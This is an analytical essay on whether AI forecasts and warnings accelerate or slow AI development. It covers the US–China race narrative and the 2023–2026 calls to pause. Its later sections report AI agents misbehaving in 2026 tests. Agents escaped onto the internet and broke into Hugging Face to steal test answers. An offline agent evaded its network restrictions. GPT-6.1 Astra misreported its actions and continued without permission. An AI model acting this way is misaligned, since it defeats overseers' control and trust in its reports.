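The clearest move from forecasting into building came in April 2025, when Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, whose figures many forecasters use, and founded Mechanize. The company makes simulated workplaces where AI models can practise office work, and it aims eventually to automate all jobs. Its investors included Friedman, Gross and Patrick Collison, who also backed Aschenbrenner's fund.

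Fear of AI doesn't seem to have driven this. Barnett has written that faster AI would benefit people alive today, and that speeding it up is morally acceptable if there are adequate safety measures. He was undecided about its effect on the very long run. He reasons from two beliefs, that powerful AI is achievable and that it is good, and anyone who studies AI trends for years may reach the first without accepting the warnings. Mechanize is therefore evidence that forecasting can train and motivate builders, but poor evidence that warnings do.

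Aschenbrenner moved from safety research to investment, while Kokotajlo left governance research at OpenAI and later wrote forecasts at a non-profit. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit that METR grew out of, now sits on OpenAI's board, where he might speed the company up or restrain it. In November he said there was a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. These few prominent careers are not enough to show whether people who expect powerful AI more often move toward developing it or away from it.

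### The case for publishing

If these forecasters had kept quiet, the laboratories would still have known nearly as much as they do now. Their employees can see unreleased models, and their executives were already raising money on predictions of AGI. Legislators, journalists and voters, who might restrain the laboratories, have no such access, so silence would have left them uninformed. Aschenbrenner could also have invested on his predictions without publishing them.

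Publication also makes forecasters accountable. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could grade *AI 2027* because they had put dates on its events. He says he also learned from writing scenarios. While working on a private one at OpenAI, he realised that companies falling behind a leader would gain a reason to ask for regulation. In one exercise for *AI 2027*, players used advanced AI to invent reliable lie detectors, which let the American and Chinese governments check that each was keeping to a treaty. Neither idea makes AI arrive sooner, and the second might help to slow it down.

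This case is strongest for measurements and weakest for advice to race. METR's figures are useful to someone writing a safety rule as well as to an investor. Aschenbrenner's instruction that America must lead is much less useful to a cautious government. *AI 2027* falls between them, because it was written by opponents of the race but tells a story in which nearly everyone with power joins it.

The possible benefits of a warning are also rarer and larger than its harms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report is certain to bring AGI forward by two weeks because it attracts some investors, and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a law that delays AGI by a year. The expected delay from the law is 0.05 × 52, or 2.6 weeks, so publishing delays AGI slightly on average, even though it speeds AGI up in 19 cases out of 20. Warnings could therefore backfire nearly every time and still be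 worth publishing. But lowering the chance of the law to 3 per cent would be enough to make the same report speed AGI up on average.

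## The story of a US–China race

In May 2025, JD Vance said that America might be unable to pause AI because China might not pause too. Companies and officials had been making similar arguments for almost eight years. The argument combines two claims. The first, that American and Chinese companies and governments compete over AI, is plainly true. The second is that both governments are racing to build AGI because whoever builds it first will dominate the world.

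People disagree about whether China is sprinting to build powerful AI. If it isn't, but decides it must because Americans keep saying there is a race, then the belief in a race will have helped cause one, much as the belief that war is inevitable helps cause a war in Merton's example. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if nobody was racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the stronger version of the story "the most dangerous fiction".

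### How the story grew

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In the Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the journalist Yi-Ling Liu traces American fears of losing such a race to that plan. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the AI race with the space race and thought it might matter even more.

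The same year, according to reporting in The New Yorker that Liu cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Musk and Brockman were also discussing China in private that summer, so the worry was at least partly sincere. But they feared that China would take OpenAI's work, which does not show that they knew of a Chinese AGI project.

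By 2021 the idea of a US–China race had official backing. The National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition. It called for more federal research money, five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The Biden administration introduced much broader controls in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Earlier restrictions had mostly applied to particular companies, but the new ones restricted China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and technical support. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes them as a decisive shift because they targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. The administration extended the controls in 2023 and 2024.

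Some of the people behind these controls had previously studied AI risk. Jason Matheny had researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and worked for Schmidt's commission before he joined the White House. Liu writes that the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The controls were meant to slow a rival rather than speed up a country's own work, but that belief easily leads to both.

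The belief that the US was racing China spread among Biden's advisers after ChatGPT's release. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that China had come up in every background conversation they had with senior officials. In late 2024, as Rendall and colleagues recount, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

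The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled some of the best American ones, on the day Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hamstrung American companies without regard to whether China would restrict its own.

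However, several of Trump's advisers did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". For Sacks, winning meant the rest of the world using American technology instead of Chinese. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose first line describes a race for global dominance, mostly serves that aim. It promises fewer regulations, faster approval of data centres, more government purchases of AI and wide adoption of American technology abroad. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission applies the Energy Department's supercomputers and data to scientific research, with the stated goal of speeding up discovery rather than building AGI.

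The Biden and Trump administrations both described AI as a race with China, but Biden's advisers wanted to reach AGI first, while Trump's wanted to sell more AI. Democrats and Republicans in Congress also talk about a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 hearing at which the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China. At the same hearing, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

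### Who gained from it

The day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the new president that America had to win the "AI War". At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which had Pentagon contracts. Liu gives this and many similar examples, drawing on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The table lists some of the main promoters of the race story. Its last column is based on what each business does, not on anything its leaders have admitted.

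| Promoter | What it wanted in order to beat China | What it stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir and Scale AI | More Pentagon spending on AI | Military contracts |
| Meta | Fewer limits on technologies such as facial recognition, and no patchwork of state AI laws | Freedom to develop its products |
| OpenAI | Faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules | Computing power, customers and training data |
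| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | The defeat of a Californian bill requiring safety tests | Lower costs for companies it owns part of |
| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chips for China | Weaker Chinese competitors |
| Nvidia | Looser controls on chips for China | Chinese customers |

OpenAI's comments on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal. Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, but Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and Anthropic wants to stop the sales. An official who believes in the race would still have to decide whether to allow those sales. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support, potentially from other countries too.

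People with little to sell also promoted the idea of a race. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had helped fund OpenAI, also funded RAND and CSET, a think tank where some of the people behind the chip controls had worked. Liu lists both among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The foundation also paid for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism goes against the publication's financial interest.

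Palantir would want military contracts whether or not China was racing, but its claims about a race may still be true. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. The missile gap is one such case, since the highest forecast of Soviet missiles came from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own.

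The race narrative has probably not brought much government money into AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 request was less than 1 per cent of the hyperscalers' capital spending that year. Military contracts with private companies added more, including contracts worth up to $10 billion for Palantir alone. Still, most of the investment boom can be explained without reference to China.

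The story of a US–China race may have had more effect on regulation. The campaign against California's bill SB 1047 included a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Opponents had several other objections, including the cost to start-ups, so we can't tell from the veto how persuasive the warning about China was. This effect is also much harder to measure than a rise in a budget, because a law that never passes leaves no spending figures to compare.

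### Was China racing to AGI?

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step, but probably not enough to reach it.

China's published plans fit that account. The AI+ Initiative, the most detailed statement of its national strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Liu. It aims to get factories, hospitals and other businesses to use AI, partly to help an economy with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does mention AGI, but only says that China will "explore development paths" for it. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much more modest. China's economic planning agency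 has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which brought great power to the countries that used them widely, even if they were invented elsewhere.

A published plan wouldn't reveal a secret project like the Soviet biological weapons programme. But even a secret AGI project would need a lot of money and chips, which are harder to hide.

Private investors put $286 billion into American AI in 2025, about 24 times the $12 billion they put into Chinese AI, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in a column in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. American developers produced 59 notable models that year and Chinese developers 35, so Chinese developers either produced far more models per dollar or relied more on money not counted in the index, perhaps from the government. Wang had told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United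 States. He may have meant only government spending, but a listener who thought he meant all spending would have wrongly concluded that China was spending more.

Bank of China has announced 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment, which Amadori and colleagues list in their notes. That is about half of what private investors put into American AI in 2025, but the bank can invest it in chip factories, robots and ordinary software without funding AGI.

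The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step Liu considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI. This is better evidence than the low spending, since companies might have spent less because American controls made advanced chips scarce in China. Scarcity should have given a government bent on AGI even more reason to move chips from less important users to one big project.

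China has not shown the secrecy typical of weapons programmes either. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have let people download many of their models, and Rendall and colleagues don't yet see the technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. However, Reuters has reported that Chinese authorities told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which suggests that the authorities consider those people's knowledge valuable.

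Chinese companies' aims differ from the government's. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. They have had less to spend than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

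Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that bigger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science, think that a true AGI would have to act in the physical world. If they are right, a country could pursue AGI through robots, and American observers who track only its data centres could miss the effort.

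The available evidence suggests that the Chinese government was probably not racing to AGI in 2025 or early 2026, although several Chinese companies wanted to build it. This is less certain for late 2026, because policy can change faster than researchers can study it.

The American government has not acted as if it were in an all-out race either. It has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls and now allows Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues also note that in its early 2025 cuts, the government dismissed most of the federal employees who worked on AI.

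### China's response to chip controls and American products

Even if China wasn't racing when the story began, it could start racing in response to American statements, export rules or products. China would have reason to respond to the rules and products even if no American had ever used the word "race".

The clearest Chinese responses have been to the chip controls. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. With less computing power, the company had to use what it had more efficiently, and other laboratories could learn from its methods. Huawei developed its own AI chip, the Ascend 910C, and combined large numbers of them in a system called CloudMatrix 384. A 2025 commentary from the University of Technology Sydney rated the 910C as comparable to leading American products.

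China then began to treat dependence on American chips as a danger even when it could buy them. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws in its chips, but Nvidia denied that the flaws existed. According to another commentary from UTS (2025), the government was likely to bar state and military buyers from purchasing the chips and to push harder for self-sufficiency.

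Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine on political economy, argues that the controls were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it. That may be true, but Chinese successes don't prove it. China wanted its own advanced chip industry long before the controls began in October 2022, and DeepSeek might have built something even better with unlimited chips. The controls could also have slowed Chinese AI for several years but left China with a stronger chip industry afterwards, lengthening the American lead at first and shortening it later.

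These are still indirect effects of belief. Suppose the US would not have imposed the broad export controls of 2022 without fear of Chinese AGI, and that the controls brought Chinese chips forward by two years. Then the fear brought the chips forward by two years, even if no Chinese engineer had heard of it. But the US might well have imposed similar controls for purely military reasons, in which case the fear contributed much less.

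*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by Rhodium Group, a consultancy that studies China, describes a "snowball effect" in which American controls and Chinese countermeasures reinforce each other. It suggests that a cornered China might seek leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a crisis there could slow AI development in both countries.

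American products have also worried Chinese officials. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information systems. Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, which carries a Reuters report, describes his appeal for stronger AI security. The models' hacking ability could have prompted his warning even if he had never heard of the race narrative. But a government that wants to defend itself against AI may decide that it needs equally capable AI of its own.

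### China's response to American talk

There is much less evidence that American talk of a race has made China build AI faster. One good example comes from Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for an AI conference when Trump's Action Plan came out. She told Liu that a Chinese participant pointed to its first line about global dominance and said it made arguing for safety guardrails in China very hard. This is only one remark, but it describes how a race narrative could fulfil itself, with people who want caution losing arguments at home because the other side has announced that it intends to win.

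Chinese officials have mostly responded to American statements with criticism. After the leaders of American AI companies gave new warnings in September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hamper good governance of AI. *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative*, an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times, accused people in Washington of exaggerating a "China AI threat" to justify more chip controls. It also suggested that American companies were using warnings about AI to keep out competitors. Chinese readers who believe this have little reason to accept American accounts of either the race or the danger.

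Catherine Thorbecke's opinion article *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that the Chinese government's more immediate worry is people using AI to tear society apart. Some Chinese scholars reject the comparison with the Cold War. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in its properties and its effects on security, and that treating China and the United States like the two Cold War superpowers ignores everyone else. University researchers don't decide how many data centres the government builds, but their article shows that some people in China have heard the race story without adopting it.

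Chinese concern about losing control of AI predates the latest American warnings. An official safety framework from September 2024 said future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A year later, an expanded version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI must "always remain under human control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar statements, including one about keeping AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

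On 16 November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance* under the name Qing Yuan. The essay warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. In an intelligence explosion, it said, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

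Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the essay does not call for slowing AI down. In it, Qing Yuan also describes AI as a strategic technology, asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment, and complains about unnamed countries that impose round after round of export controls. Qing Yuan writes that those controls have reduced trust between the great powers and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay proposes starting with easier subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

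According to jacquesthibs, some readers take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. On 27 November the journal's website ran an extract that kept the warning about human survival but left out the passage on export controls. The editors may only have been short of space, but they at least did not want to hide the warning.

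The essay is evidence against the simple story that China will race because Americans predict it will. Qing Yuan resented American chip rules and was alarmed by the idea of uncontrollable AI. That alarm could still lead to a race if Chinese leaders decide that superintelligence is near and that only their own country can be trusted with it. Altman and Musk, for example, went from alarm about AI to building it in a few months.

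So far the two governments have moved towards limited cooperation. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* reports that after a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Scott Bessent, his treasury secretary, said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Bessent had written in the spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. China's account of the November meeting adds little detail, so it is too early to know what the guardrails are.

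### What a lead could buy

Critics of the race narrative accept that the United States and China are rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition between them inevitable for now. China announced in 2026 that it was forming an AI cooperation organisation with 38 countries, while the United States was preparing to press its partners to choose sides. A country may reasonably want its rival to have weaker military AI even if neither ever builds AGI.

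Amodei has made one of the best-known cases for staying ahead. In a 2024 essay he proposed that a group of democracies develop AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. The democracies would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits in return for becoming more democratic. Aschenbrenner argued that a large lead could also make AI safer, because the leading country could stop to solve a safety problem without being overtaken.

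Suppose, for illustration, that at their present pace American laboratories will reach AGI in 60 months and Chinese ones in 66. A sprint would cut the American time to 48 months. If China didn't react, the American lead would grow from 6 months to 18, and the Americans could spend the extra year on safety research on nearly finished systems.

If China responded by speeding up and reached AGI in 57 months, the lead would grow only to 9 months. The sprint would have given up 12 months of earlier safety research to gain 3 more months at the end. That is worthwhile only if a month of research on nearly finished systems achieves more than four months of earlier research. It might, if Anthropic's founders were right about the value of studying the most capable models. But the case for a sprint is much stronger if the rival keeps to its old pace, and the race narrative is based on the assumption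 that the rival is determined to win.

A government must also be willing to use its lead to work on safety. Schmidt and Wang, who had both done much to promote the race, warned in 2025 with the researcher Dan Hendrycks that fear of losing could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Officials that afraid of losing would not pause just because their country was nine months ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

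They also object to Aschenbrenner's plan because China might attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage, and because a government with the only superintelligence could use it to become a dictatorship. A lead could still be useful if a country can keep it without sprinting, for example by protecting its secrets. The country may then gain time to work on safety without pushing its rival to go faster.

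### An experiment with a crisis

One small experiment tested whether imagining a conflict over AI makes people expect less cooperation. The participants were 42 people from an online group whose members tend to know a lot about AI risk. They estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate in each of four ways during the next 100 years.

About half of the participants, chosen at random, first read a story that asked them to imagine being the American president. In the story, China had built an AI that was rapidly improving itself, and within weeks China would put that AI in charge of all Chinese systems, including the military. The president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike, and 38 per cent of these participants authorised it. Participants who read the story later gave higher estimates than those who had read nothing.

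| Cooperation in the next 100 years | Average estimate without the story | Average estimate after the story |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| A jointly monitored project for most AI research | 13% | 20% |

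If the story had no effect, a combined result this strong would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. So the frightening story may have made cooperation seem more likely, perhaps because people who had just imagined a war thought governments would want to avoid one.

But each group had only about 21 people, so a few unusual answers could have moved the averages. The comparison group read no story, so any vivid scenario might have had the same effect. The participants also read about an emergency, while most Americans who hear the race narrative hear that China is close behind and that regulation will let China win. To test that message, researchers would have to give it to a much larger and more ordinary group of people and ask whether they would accept weaker safety rules to stay ahead.

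## Calls to slow down, from the 2023 pause letter to September 2026

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted all the main developers to join the pause and outsiders to be able to verify it. If the companies did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a pause. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers.

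No frontier laboratory agreed to the six-month pause. Altman complained in April that the letter lacked technical detail about what to pause, but added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. For part of those six months, OpenAI may therefore have done what the signatories wanted, but for its own reasons.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had not signed the March letter, but they signed this statement, which did not commit them to any action.

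### What the signatories did next

Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. When he presented xAI to the public in July, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. The company released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. So he was setting up a competitor for most of the six months in which he wanted others to pause. The letter can't have caused this, because he had registered the company first.

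Some critics suspected that Musk wanted time to catch up. The proposed pause would have suited a newcomer like xAI, since it applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and xAI's first model was weaker than that. But Musk had feared AI for a decade by then, and that fear had already led him to help found one AI laboratory.

Emad Mostaque signed the letter, and his company, Stability AI, released a new language model the following month. Bengio turned his research towards safety and started a non-profit for it in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the May statement, had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. These well-known people are not a fair sample, but the two who ran AI companies kept building, and neither of the two professors started an AI company.

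Governments responded to the alarm of 2023, but they did not impose a pause. In July the leading American developers, including OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. OpenAI then founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for shared safety standards, with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November, and Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test new models.

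It is hard to say how much of this came from the letter and the statement, because ChatGPT had already made politicians pay attention. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, began as a proposal in 2021. None of these measures limited how fast a company could improve its models, and Trump revoked Biden's order in 2025. Anthropic later supported state bills in California, New York and Illinois, but these were about transparency, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

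Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he thinks studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to pausing for laboratory research, but a weaker one to pausing to set up inspections and negotiate with other countries, which takes years and doesn't require a dangerous model.

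### The appeals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories thought no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording.

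An accident at OpenAI had made the danger easier to believe in. The company was testing how well its AI agents could find security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Common Dreams reports that about 1,200 agents swapped techniques on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, some of them escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to their test.

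On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, added that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Telling the Future.

Amodei published his essay four days later. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

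1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders watch Anthropic but does not slow it down, and that every step that would slow it down depends on someone else. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so Amodei wanted the American government to exempt them.

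Altman agreed with the essay within an hour and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI as well. The next day, he said companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Hassabis also supported a slower pace, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Zuckerberg did not, and said companies already had strong incentives to make their systems safe. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same (The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*).

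A reporter asked President Trump about this at a golf tournament in Ireland on 13 September. Trump said that America was ahead of China and should stay there, and that "whoever wins AI wins". He said "you could put up guardrails", but thought negative forces were bringing up things that would never happen. The following Monday, he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

Two weeks later Trump was somewhat more receptive. On 29 September he and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists terms including internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a committee of each company's board. The accord does not limit the speed of AI development. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*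 reports Trump saying the same day that there would be a winner and a loser and probably no second place.

### Which companies slowed down

OpenAI had slowed down before Amodei asked anyone to. The table lists what the company and Anthropic are known to have held back in the second half of 2026.

| Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
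| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Still on hold in mid-September |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Late September to 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled in late September |
| Anthropic | Training of its next model | From November until at least January |
| Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | No date given |

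OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the two-week pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Smaller training runs continued during the pause. OpenAI used the time to cut its research systems off from one another and from the internet, and to extend its monitoring, which uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also set a new rule that staff should stop an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false.

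The rule failed less than five weeks after OpenAI announced it. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to be working offline got round its network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help 18 times. The automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the test two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI then decided to pause all similar work on its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October without live internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

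In testing, GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's account and notes that GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month. By 17 November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models, so release dates moved only by weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

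None of OpenAI's main rivals is known to have joined its two-week pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards were good enough and that it didn't need to slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes Meta as speeding up. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Zvi suggested that Anthropic could now hold back its strongest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic announced two new models on 9 November, though it is debatable whether a rival had caught up by then.

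Anthropic later moved the start of its next training run from November to January to improve its protection against theft and the reliability of its models, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said this was a precaution and not a response to any incident. Anthropic's delay is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that belief in danger can slow AI. OpenAI's security had just failed, and the company might have stopped to fix it whatever its managers thought about superintelligence.

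The delay is still small compared with the acceleration that prompted it. METR had found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in earlier years. A laboratory working at that rate could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in the rest of the year as it used to make in about 21 months. Anthropic did not stop completely, since smaller research projects continued.

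Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making better models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add at most 12 weeks. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add 12 to 18 months over six generations. In September, Amodei had said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By that estimate, the voluntary wait is far too short and the legal one might be about long enough.

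### What turns alarm into restraint

Musk asked for a pause but started a company anyway because he didn't expect others to stop. In the two-laboratory game, too, holding back makes sense only for a laboratory that thinks its rival will probably do the same. Amodei still rejects a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

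Companies need less trust in one another to agree to a pause if they can check whether the others are keeping to it. Suppose two laboratories are considering a 26-week pause, and each thinks a pause that both keep is worth as much as a 10-week lead. If one cheats, the other falls a week behind for each week that passes before it finds out and resumes work. Let c be the chance that the rival cheats and d the number of weeks it takes to discover this. Agreeing is worthwhile if 10(1 − c) is greater than dc, which means that c must be below 10/(10 + d). A laboratory that wouldn't discover cheating until the end of the 26 weeks should agree only if it puts the chance of cheating below 28 per cent. One that would find out in two weeks could agree even if it put the chance at 80 per cent.

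This is why the embedded evaluators may matter more than they seem to, even though they don't slow anything down themselves. Amodei calls them the key step for verifying any promise about pace. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a joint standards body by early 2027.

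Checking whether another country has slowed down is harder. Amodei would like an international speed limit on AI that improves itself, and he compares it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. Each side could check that cap by counting the other's launchers from satellites. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training the next model. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Amodei thinks a broad international pause is unlikely soon because compliance would be hard to verify and someone might cheat.

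It also matters whether the worried person can build AI. Coxon could resign and Hinton could give interviews, but neither could easily raise billions of dollars for a laboratory. Altman and Musk could, so they were able to respond to their fear by building. A warning can therefore make nearly everyone who hears it more cautious and still speed AI up, if the few exceptions can raise enough money. The same people are also the only ones who can order a pause at a frontier laboratory. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks that summer without waiting for its rivals, although more than 1,200 industry employees said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. They may have been right about a longer slowdown.

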